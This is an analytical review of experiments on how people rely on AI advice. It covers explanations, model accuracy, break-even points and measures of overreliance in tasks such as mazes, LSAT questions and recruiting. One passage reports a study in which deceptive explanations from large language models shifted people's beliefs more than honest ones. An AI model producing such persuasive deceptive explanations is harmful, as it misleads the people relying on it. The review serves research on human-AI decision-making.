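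A simple version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose that a right answer is worth V to a person and that checking costs her c in time and effort but always reveals the truth. If she accepts the prediction unchecked, she is right with probability a, so checking is worthwhile when

(1 − a)V > c.

If a model is right 80 percent of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a person should check the model's answer when the effort of checking is worth less than ten cents to her. If a correct answer earns one cent, that threshold falls to a fifth of a cent. An explanation helps if it brings the effort of checking below the threshold.

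The team tested this with mazes, in which participants had to find the one exit out of four that a path from the start could reach. The simulated AI was right on 80 percent of the mazes, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in a pilot study. In most conditions with explanations, the software drew the AI's path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall at some point, so anyone who followed it with their eyes could find the mistake. Across five studies with 731 people, the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward:

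| Comparison | Acceptance of wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Drawn path or no explanation, mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares | No clear difference |
| Drawn path or no explanation, mazes of 50 × 50 squares | Lower with the path |
| Drawn path or a list of moves ("left, up, right"), two larger sizes | Lower with the drawn path |
| Path that turns blue after crossing a wall, largest size | None accepted |
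| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per maze, largest size | Lower with the larger bonus |

In the largest mazes, the drawn path also raised accuracy. In the last study, people gave up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow, as the argument predicts. The zero acceptance rate for wrong predictions with the blue path comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three such predictions. If their decisions were independent, a true rate of up to 6 or 7 percent could have produced this result.

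These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the reason they work may be specific to mazes. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Even a careful reader can't tell whether a review is fake from a list of the words that most influenced the model, because the list only describes the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common kinds of explanation don't show whether a prediction is true.

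### Testing the cost-benefit argument against the null results

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because judging the tone of a text is too easy to need help, while the explanations for the law school questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but such reasons are easy to find after the results are known. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that a drawn path would help in their own 25 × 25 mazes, and when it didn't, they proposed that those mazes weren't hard enough. Researchers could make the argument easier to test by measuring, before the experiment, how long people take to solve a case alone and how long they take to check the AI's answer with the explanation.

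People can't use an explanation to find errors if they skip it, and in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

The argument accounts less easily for explanations that make people accept more wrong advice. If checking isn't worth the effort, people should treat a prediction with an explanation as they treat one without. They did so in the mazes, where adding a written list of moves to the prediction made no difference. But the bar charts for job applicants led people towards wrong ratings, and even randomly chosen highlights made Lai and Tan's participants agree with the model more. Persuasion must have played a part in these cases, perhaps because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of a competent system.

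The argument also predicts that people who know how accurate their model is will read explanations less as it improves, because the benefit of checking is proportional to 1 − a. That benefit is four times as large with an 80 percent accurate model as with a 95 percent accurate one, so a design that works at 80 percent may fail at 95. People's behaviour with Papenmeier's 97 percent accurate classifier is consistent with this prediction, but the maze experiments did not test it, since the AI in all the main comparisons was right about 80 percent of the time.

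### Explanations written by language models

Language models can fluently explain almost any answer, which makes their explanations easier to read but doesn't make them true. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with other kinds of help on two tasks. In one, people solved Raven matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In the other, they answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on 60% of them in each task. Each group had 20 people.

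People working alone solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles. The groups with AI help all solved between 53 and 61 percent, with no significant differences between them. People who read a language model's explanation accepted 84 percent of its right answers but found the right solution in only 16 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The 16 percent isn't surprising, given how few puzzles people could solve alone.

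The LSAT results were quite different:

| Help with LSAT questions | Accepted the AI's right answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

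The explanations by ChatGPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, seem to have worked as explanations should. People accepted many more right answers, recovered from more mistakes, and were more accurate than the model advising them. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, so the contrast between the last two rows suggests that earlier null results may have depended partly on how the explanations were written. Participants rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as clearer than the experts', which fits the idea that explanations work when they are easy to check.

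The rise in accepted right answers is large, but the rise in recovery is less certain (38 of 80 decisions, compared with 22 of 80). Cohen and colleagues report a highly significant difference in recovery between the four groups, but their test statistic is identical to the one for overall accuracy and is probably a copying error. If all the decisions are treated as independent, the four groups' recovery rates do not differ significantly (p is about 0.07).

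The success also depends on the model being only 60 percent accurate. If people kept accepting 89.2 percent of its right answers and recovering from 47.5 percent of its mistakes, they would outperform it only if it was less than about 81 percent accurate. With a 95 percent accurate model, they would be right 87 percent of the time and would do better to accept every answer.

Fluent explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive than a right one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*). If the same happened with advice, s_w would be higher than s_c, and people would need a model more accurate than themselves just to keep the advice from lowering their accuracy.

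### Revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages

Most experiments compare a group that sees a prediction with a group that sees a prediction and an explanation. Cohen and colleagues also showed the same people the prediction first and then the explanation. In this study, 27 participants answered each Raven puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a paragraph by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their answer at each stage.

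| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The explanation's effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, though with 27 people the study could have missed a moderate difference.

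Showing the prediction first and the explanation afterward separates their effects within each person, so the study needs fewer participants. But people have already answered twice when they read the explanation, and they may be reluctant to change their answer again. An explanation shown with the prediction could have more influence. To measure this, researchers can add a group that sees both together after the first answer. The concern seems minor for these puzzles, because explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the one-step study either.

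Another kind of staging delays the AI's advice or shows it only in some cases. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance but made people disregard correct advice more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, where designs that made people think before they saw the AI's explanation reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

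Such designs have the opposite effect to persuasive explanations. If they lower both switch rates by the same amount, they improve decisions when the model is less accurate than the person and worsen them when it is more accurate. A researcher who tests such a design with a model that is right half the time, and reports only overreliance, will make the design look better than it would be with an accurate model.

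### Testing explanations at more than one level of accuracy

The finding supported across the widest range of accuracy levels is that nonsensical highlights lower people's opinion of a classifier. This happened in two different tasks, with classifiers that were between 70 and 97 percent accurate. The evidence that explanations help people reject wrong predictions comes from one accuracy level in each task, 80 percent in the mazes and 60 percent on the LSAT questions. None of these experiments varied model accuracy while using explanations that people could easily check, so it is unknown whether explanations would still help with a better model, when mistakes are rarer and people have less reason to look for them.

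The obvious experiment tests a more and a less accurate model, each with and without explanations, in four groups. It needs many people because accurate models make few mistakes. Suppose researchers want to detect whether an explanation changes s_w by ten percentage points more with one model than with the other. If s_w is around 0.25 to 0.30, each group needs about 630 cases in which the person is right at first and the model is wrong. If people are right at first 65 percent of the time, judge 40 cases each, and make errors independently of the model, each person sees an average of about five such cases with an 80 percent accurate model, but only 1.3 with a 95 percent accurate one. Each group then needs at least 120 people for the first model and 480 for the second.

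A less demanding design could be based on Yin and colleagues' third speed-dating experiment. In the first block, the model is right on 60 or 95 percent of the cases, depending on the group, and people see the outcomes. In the second block, every group receives the same predictions, including enough mistakes to measure s_w well, and half of each group sees explanations throughout. The second block tests whether people who have come to trust a model still read its explanations closely enough to catch its errors.

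## Comparing aided with unaided decisions at several levels of accuracy

To find the break-even accuracy directly, researchers measure how much better or worse people do with a model than without it at several levels of model accuracy, then identify the level at which the difference crosses zero. This requires an unaided control group and at least three levels of model accuracy, some below people's own accuracy and some above it. Two levels can show that the difference changes sign, but researchers need a third to check whether it changes linearly between them. Everyone also has to judge the same cases, because otherwise people given a weaker model may also get harder cases.

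Hardly any experiments test several levels of AI accuracy on the same cases and also include an unaided group. *To Tell the Truth* had three levels of accuracy but used a different set of transcripts for each. Loconte and colleagues' lie detection study had no unaided group. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had one, but tested only predictions that were 80 percent accurate. Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with offensive tweets comes close, but its classifiers were 3 and 76 percent accurate, too far apart to show where aided decisions become better than unaided ones. Only one team's image classification experiments, beginning with *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), meet all three conditions with usefully spaced levels, if people's unaided answers can stand in for a separate control group.

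### How uncertain a crossing is

Suppose people are 3 percentage points less accurate with a model than without it when the model is 55 percent accurate, 1 point more accurate when it is 65 percent accurate, and 6 points more accurate when it is 80 percent accurate. The difference rises by 4 points between the first two levels, so by linear interpolation it reaches zero three quarters of the way between them, at a model accuracy of 62.5 percent.

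If each difference has a standard error of 2 points, which requires about 1,100 independent decisions per group, neither the loss of 3 points nor the gain of 1 is statistically significant. If the errors in the differences are also independent, the rise of 4 points between them has a standard error of 2.8, so those two results alone are compatible with a crossing at any model accuracy or with no crossing.

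The third result helps considerably in estimating the break-even accuracy. If the person's and the model's errors are independent and switch rates stay constant, the break-even formula predicts a straight line, and the best-fitting line crosses zero at 62.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 70 percent. The interval widens to 52 to 72 percent when all three differences use the same unaided group, as in most experiments, because an error in that group shifts them together. If the unaided group scored 2 points too high, the true differences would be −1, +3 and +8, and the line would cross zero at 57.5 percent. If it scored 2 points too low, they would be −5, −1 and +4, and the line would cross at 68 percent.

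An experiment like this couldn't distinguish a break-even point of 70 percent, the figure from automation research, from one equal to people's own accuracy of, say, 65 percent. Estimating the break-even point to within 3 points either way would require roughly 10,000 independent decisions in each of the four groups. It makes sense to put more people in the unaided group than in the others, since every comparison uses it.

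### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The best-known claim that a better model can be a worse assistant comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022). The experiment hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the recruiters' decisions could be checked against the applicants' scores.

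Recruiters worked with no AI, with one of two real algorithms that were right about 75 or 85 percent of the time, or with a "perfect" one that simply reported the truth. They knew which accuracy to expect. They judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right, and then 32 without feedback. The results below cover those 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The AI columns add the estimated effect of each AI to the unaided average:

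| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score combining correctness and confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

All three AIs were more accurate than recruiters working alone, so the experiment can't show where advice starts to do harm. It is famous for the comparison between the middle columns, where Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the worse AI were more accurate than those with the better one. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point (p = 0.52), with a 95 percent interval from about 4 points in favour of the worse AI to 2 points in favour of the better one. The evidence is stronger on the ten-point score (p = 0.06, or 0.05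 with more control variables), which gives 10 for a confident correct decision and 1 for a confident wrong one. The recruiters with the worse AI may therefore have matched their confidence to their decisions better, but the experiment doesn't establish that they made more correct decisions.

The better AI does seem to have helped less than one would expect. With independent errors and the pooled switch rates of Berger and colleagues, the break-even formula predicts gains of 3.4, 5.8 and 9.4 points from the three AIs. The measured gains were 3.1, 2.1 and 12.5 points. The gain from the 85 percent AI differed most from its prediction, falling short by more than twice its standard error of 1.4 points.

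The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also strange. A recruiter who was right 72.3 percent of the time and ignored the 75 percent AI would still have agreed with about 61 percent of its recommendations if their errors were independent, and with more if the errors overlapped. The recruiters who had this AI agreed with only 53 percent. They were also right on 75.4 percent of applications, so they must have rejected about 95 percent of its wrong recommendations and nearly a third of its right ones. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 85 percent AI rejected only about half of its wrong recommendations. Either the worse AI made recruiters extraordinarily good at catching mistakes, or its accuracy on these applications or the measure of following it differed somewhat from what the description implies.

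### Does better advice reduce effort?

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a theory of effort. A recruiter can pay a cost C, in time and trouble, to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. Otherwise she goes by the AI's signal, a number s between 0 and 1. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the probability that the candidate is good is

s^(k − 1) / (s^(k − 1) + (1 − s)^(k − 1)),

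where k measures the AI's precision. At k = 1 the signal is worthless, and as k grows it pushes this probability towards 0 or 1. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she checks the candidate only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range. She therefore checks less, and may make more mistakes overall, because she now accepts fairly confident signals that she would once have checked.

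With equal numbers of good and bad candidates, someone who always follows the AI is right with probability 1 − 2^(−k). An accuracy of 75 percent therefore means k = 2, and 85 percent means k of about 2.74. If checking costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth, the theory predicts:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications checked, in theory | 100% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
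| Correct decisions, in theory | 100% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Seconds per application, measured | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The better AI leads to worse decisions here, but only by 0.6 points, which is about the largest gap between these two AIs at any value of C. When the burden of checking exceeds about a fifth of the value of a correct decision, the better AI leads to better decisions. The experiment would have needed to be far larger to detect a difference of 0.6 points.

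The theory also assumes that people working alone make no mistakes, so an imperfect AI can only hurt them. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that a more realistic version would produce a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one. The measured times are a more serious problem for the theory. In the theory, people without AI work hardest and effort declines from there. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85 percent AI took about as long as those with no AI, while the 75 percent group took ten seconds longer than everyone else. Clicks did not differ significantly between groups. These results look more like recruiters slowing down with a mediocre AI than like recruiters making less effort with a good one. They may have spent the extra time puzzling over recommendations they disagreed with, or the instructions may have made them more cautious by describing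 the 75 percent AI less warmly and saying it had made "some mistakes" instead of "a few".

Two further analyses are inconclusive. One estimates that following the AI more often lowered the ten-point score, relying on the random assignment of recruiters to the better or worse AI to vary how often they followed it. But the assignment also changed the advice itself, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of following. The other analysis finds that the worse AI helped mainly experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

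*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested the effort mechanism in a fact-checking experiment. Participants classified statements as true or false after seeing an AI's calibrated probability that the statement was true. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of the better information.

The test depends on the shape of V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. Suppose one AI gives two statements a probability of 75 percent each, and a more informative one gives them 60 and 90 percent. If V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, the average of V(60%) and V(90%) is at least as high as V(75%), so people do no worse with the more informative AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a convex curve. If people respond to a given probability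 in the same way whichever AI it comes from, a more informative calibrated AI should therefore never lower their accuracy in this task. When the AI's predictions were confident, people were still less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they overrated their own information.

Kong and colleagues also derive a range in which improving the AI makes people less accurate, but in their theory this happens because people double count shared evidence, not because they are lazy. Experiments have not yet clearly shown either effect.

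### An AI worse than its users that still helped

In experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, participants sorted 256 photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and bicycle. The researchers added eight levels of noise to the photographs, from none to so much that people did little better than chance. They trained one neural network for three different lengths of time to produce a classifier less accurate than the average person, one about equally accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with one of the three, and the display shaded each category according to the probability the classifier assigned to it. Participants did not know the classifier's accuracy, but they saw the right answer after every photograph.

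Sixty people saw this display together with the photograph, and also classified a quarter of the photographs without it. Another 75 first answered alone and then saw the display:

| Classifier | Its accuracy compared with people's | Accuracy with the AI, shown at once | Accuracy with the AI, shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | 57% | 56% |
| B | About the same | 62% | 61% |
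| C | Higher | 68% | 65% |

People did better with all three classifiers than without them, even with classifier A, which was less accurate than they were. The break-even accuracy in this task must therefore be lower than classifier A's. Tejeda and colleagues plot unaided accuracy at each noise level but don't state an average, so it's hard to say how far classifier A's accuracy was below people's own.

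The same team repeated the task with a deliberately worse classifier in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). This classifier, A, had no training on distorted photographs and scored well below people. The 135 participants still improved on their first answers on average, whether or not they saw the classifier's confidence. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14 percent with the best classifier but lowered them by 23 percent with the worst, whose confidence scores were also the least reliable. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) also found gains with all three classifiers among 132 participants. These replications are useful, but they come from one laboratory and one set of photographs.

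An AI that is less accurate than a person overall can still help her if it does better on the cases she finds hard. For example, if half the photographs are clear and half are noisy, a person might be right on 95 percent of the clear ones and 20 percent of the noisy ones, or 57.5 percent overall. The AI might be right on 70 and 35 percent, or 52.5 percent overall. If she takes its answer only on the noisy photographs, she is right 65 percent of the time. She only needs to know when she is guessing, which is easy with photographs because anyone can see whether a picture is clear. Participants switched mostly when they were unsure and the classifier was confident. In an analysis, the average participant's approach beat at least 87 percent of the other ways to combine the two levels of confidence, whichever classifier they had.

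### The same comparison in other tasks

People reading a hotel review or a criminal record get much less warning that they are about to be wrong. The table below sets the recruiters' results beside those of earlier experiments, in order of how far the model was ahead of the people:

| Task and study | Unaided | Model | Aided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the real contestant, weakest AI (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | 30.1% | 20% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
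| Chest X-rays, low threshold (Tomiyama and colleagues) | 68% | 61% | 68% | Under 0.5 lower |
| Income, with confidence scores (Ma and colleagues) | 72.1% | 70% | 72.0% | −0.1 |
| Spotting the real contestant, middle AI | 39.8% | 40% | 37.5% | −2.3 |
| Income (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 70.5% | 73% | 74.0% | +3.5 |
| Job applications (Dell’Acqua) | 72.3% | 75% | 75.4% | +3.1 |
| Reoffending (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) | 60.2% | 68% | 61.6% | +1.4 |
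| Reoffending (Vaccaro and Waldo) | 54.2% | 65.0% | 51.0% | −3.2 |
| Job applications, better AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% | +2.1 |
| Lies about weekend plans (von Schenk and colleagues) | 46.5% | 66.9% | 56.5% | +10.0 |
| Spotting the real contestant, best AI | 37.4% | 60% | 47.9% | +10.5 |
| Job applications, perfect AI | 72.3% | 100% | 84.8% | +12.5 |
| Fake hotel reviews, label only (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87% | 61.9% | +10.8 |

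In the first four rows, the model was less accurate than the people or about as accurate, and nobody gained. In the last four, it was at least 20 points ahead, and people gained 10 to 13 points. Results in the rows between are mixed, and several of those changes were not significant. The pattern is roughly consistent with a break-even accuracy close to people's own, though the experiments differ in too many ways to fit a line through them. A fixed threshold of 70 percent fits badly, since users of the 60 percent AI gained more than 10 points while users of the 70 percent income model gained nothing.

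*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much larger collection of results and suggests a lower break-even. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), losses were common in decision tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising.

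Where the AI is better alone, the combination counts as a gain only if it beats the AI, so a person who rises from 51 to 62 percent with an 87 percent accurate model counts as a loss. Such a loss is not evidence that AI makes people's decisions worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that putting people in charge of the final decision gives worse results when they do worse than the AI alone. That's true compared with letting the AI decide, but it doesn't show whether the people would have done better without the AI.

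The experiments in which people alone did better than the AI alone are more informative about break-even, because they compare aided people with unaided people. Aided people tended to do better in these experiments, so an AI that was less accurate than its users helped them on average, as in the photograph task. Chance probably makes this gain look smaller than it is, because an unaided group that scores too high by luck is more likely to appear better than the AI, and its high score reduces the measured gain. But these experiments may also involve the kinds of task, like recognizing objects, where people know when they need help.

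### Wrong advice and the option of not answering

Participants in nearly all these experiments had to choose an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost all the questions wrong. Some newer models often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments test how people respond to bad advice and don't measure how often assistants give it.

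Without stakes, 36 percent of answers in the first experiment were "I don't know" when participants had no AI, and 6 percent when they could consult one. In a replication with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The second and third experiments also paid some participants ten cents for a correct answer, took ten cents for a wrong one and left their earnings unchanged if they declined:

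| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI → AI | Correct: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |

In the second experiment, when there were no stakes, participants' confidence in their answers rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI. A final experiment displayed the advice automatically, and people again almost stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to mere access to AI. But in the second and third experiments, participants who could ask for advice did so on an average of 4.5 to 5.4 of the six questions, so most of them were reacting to an actual answer.

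If the AI is never right, the break-even formula reduces to a loss of s_w × h. If the figures in the last column are shares of all questions, participants gave up 61 to 64 percent of the correct answers they would otherwise have given when no money was at stake, and 41 to 48 percent when it was. Both ranges are far above the pooled estimate of 20 percent. Relying on the AI may still have been reasonable, since participants had no feedback to warn them and an AI is usually a good source for film trivia.

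Accuracy also understates the harm. In the third experiment with stakes, correct answers fell by 11 percentage points, but wrong answers rose from 32 to 76 percent because people who would have declined to answer gave the AI's answer instead. The average loss per question rose from half a cent to 6 cents. Doctors who can order another test and moderators who can pass a case on can also decline to decide. Experiments in such settings should allow "I don't know" and look for the model accuracy at which people's total payoff, rather than their accuracy, is the same with the AI as without it.

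### Advice compared with an independent vote

The order in which people and the AI contribute may also be a reason advice helps too little. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, decisions were 4.45 percentage points more accurate (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.3) when an independent second person settled disagreements between the first person and the AI than when people were given advice.

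If errors are independent and both people are equally good, the procedure's accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees. Setting their sum equal to h gives a = 0.5 for any h. In a yes-or-no task, an independent vote is therefore more accurate than one person whenever the AI beats chance, even if the people are right 90 percent of the time, and no one has to judge whether the AI can be trusted.

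Real errors aren't independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI slightly more often than not. Splitting Berger and colleagues' results by whether the AI was right gives a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be for its advice to help, even though each dataset had an AI of fixed accuracy. Advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points on cases the AI got right and lowered it by about 5.3 on cases it got wrong. If people kept responding the same way while the mix of cases changed, the gains and losses would cancel when the AI was right about 49 percent of the time. That is well below the 64 percent the switching formula gave earlier, because that calculation kept the share of cases that both the person and the AI get right at 56 percent however inaccurate the AI became. By the same method, the independent vote beats advice only if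 the AI is right on more than about 53 percent of cases.

The comparison slightly favors the vote, because it uses a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage must come from that extra judgment. A fairer test would give the advice group the same help, for example by letting a second person who has also seen the advice settle cases where the first rejects it. The vote helped the least accurate third of people most, by 8 points, and the most accurate third least, by 1.9 points.

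### Following too much, or following on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separately measures two losses in people's decisions, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from following it on the wrong cases. Its ideal decision-maker sees the same information as the person and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right.

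In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person and an AI agree on 60 and are both right on 50 of those. In 20 of the disagreements, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being right, and in the other 20 it has a 30 percent chance. On average, the AI alone gets 72 right and the person alone gets 68, so the baseline is 72, the better of the two. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first 20 disagreements and the person in the other 20, and gets 80 right on average, so using both sources well adds 8 correct decisions to the baseline.

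Suppose one person follows the AI in 20 disagreements picked at random and gets 70 cases right. She follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so her overall level of reliance causes no loss. All 10 cases she loses count as discrimination loss in this framework, and she needs help spotting the AI's mistakes. A second person follows the AI in 30 disagreements, including all 20 where it is probably right, and gets 76 cases right. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the AI 30 times could do no better, so the second person's whole loss of 4 cases is reliance loss, and he only needs to be a little more sceptical.

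The framework divides both losses by the 8 cases at stake, which shows whether an experiment leaves room for people to do better than the AI. Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews left almost none, because the model was so much more accurate than people that even an ideal decision-maker with access to their judgments barely improved on always following it.

On the law school questions of Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, nearly all of people's loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. That is to be expected when people and the AI are evenly matched, as they were here. The original paper suggested that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss.

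The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. If almost every case is unique, treating the observed results as the true probabilities gives that decision-maker something close to hindsight. The paper's main figures use this standard, but a check that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions. To learn how much people could realistically gain, an experimenter should still estimate the probabilities on one part of the data and score the ideal decision-maker on another.
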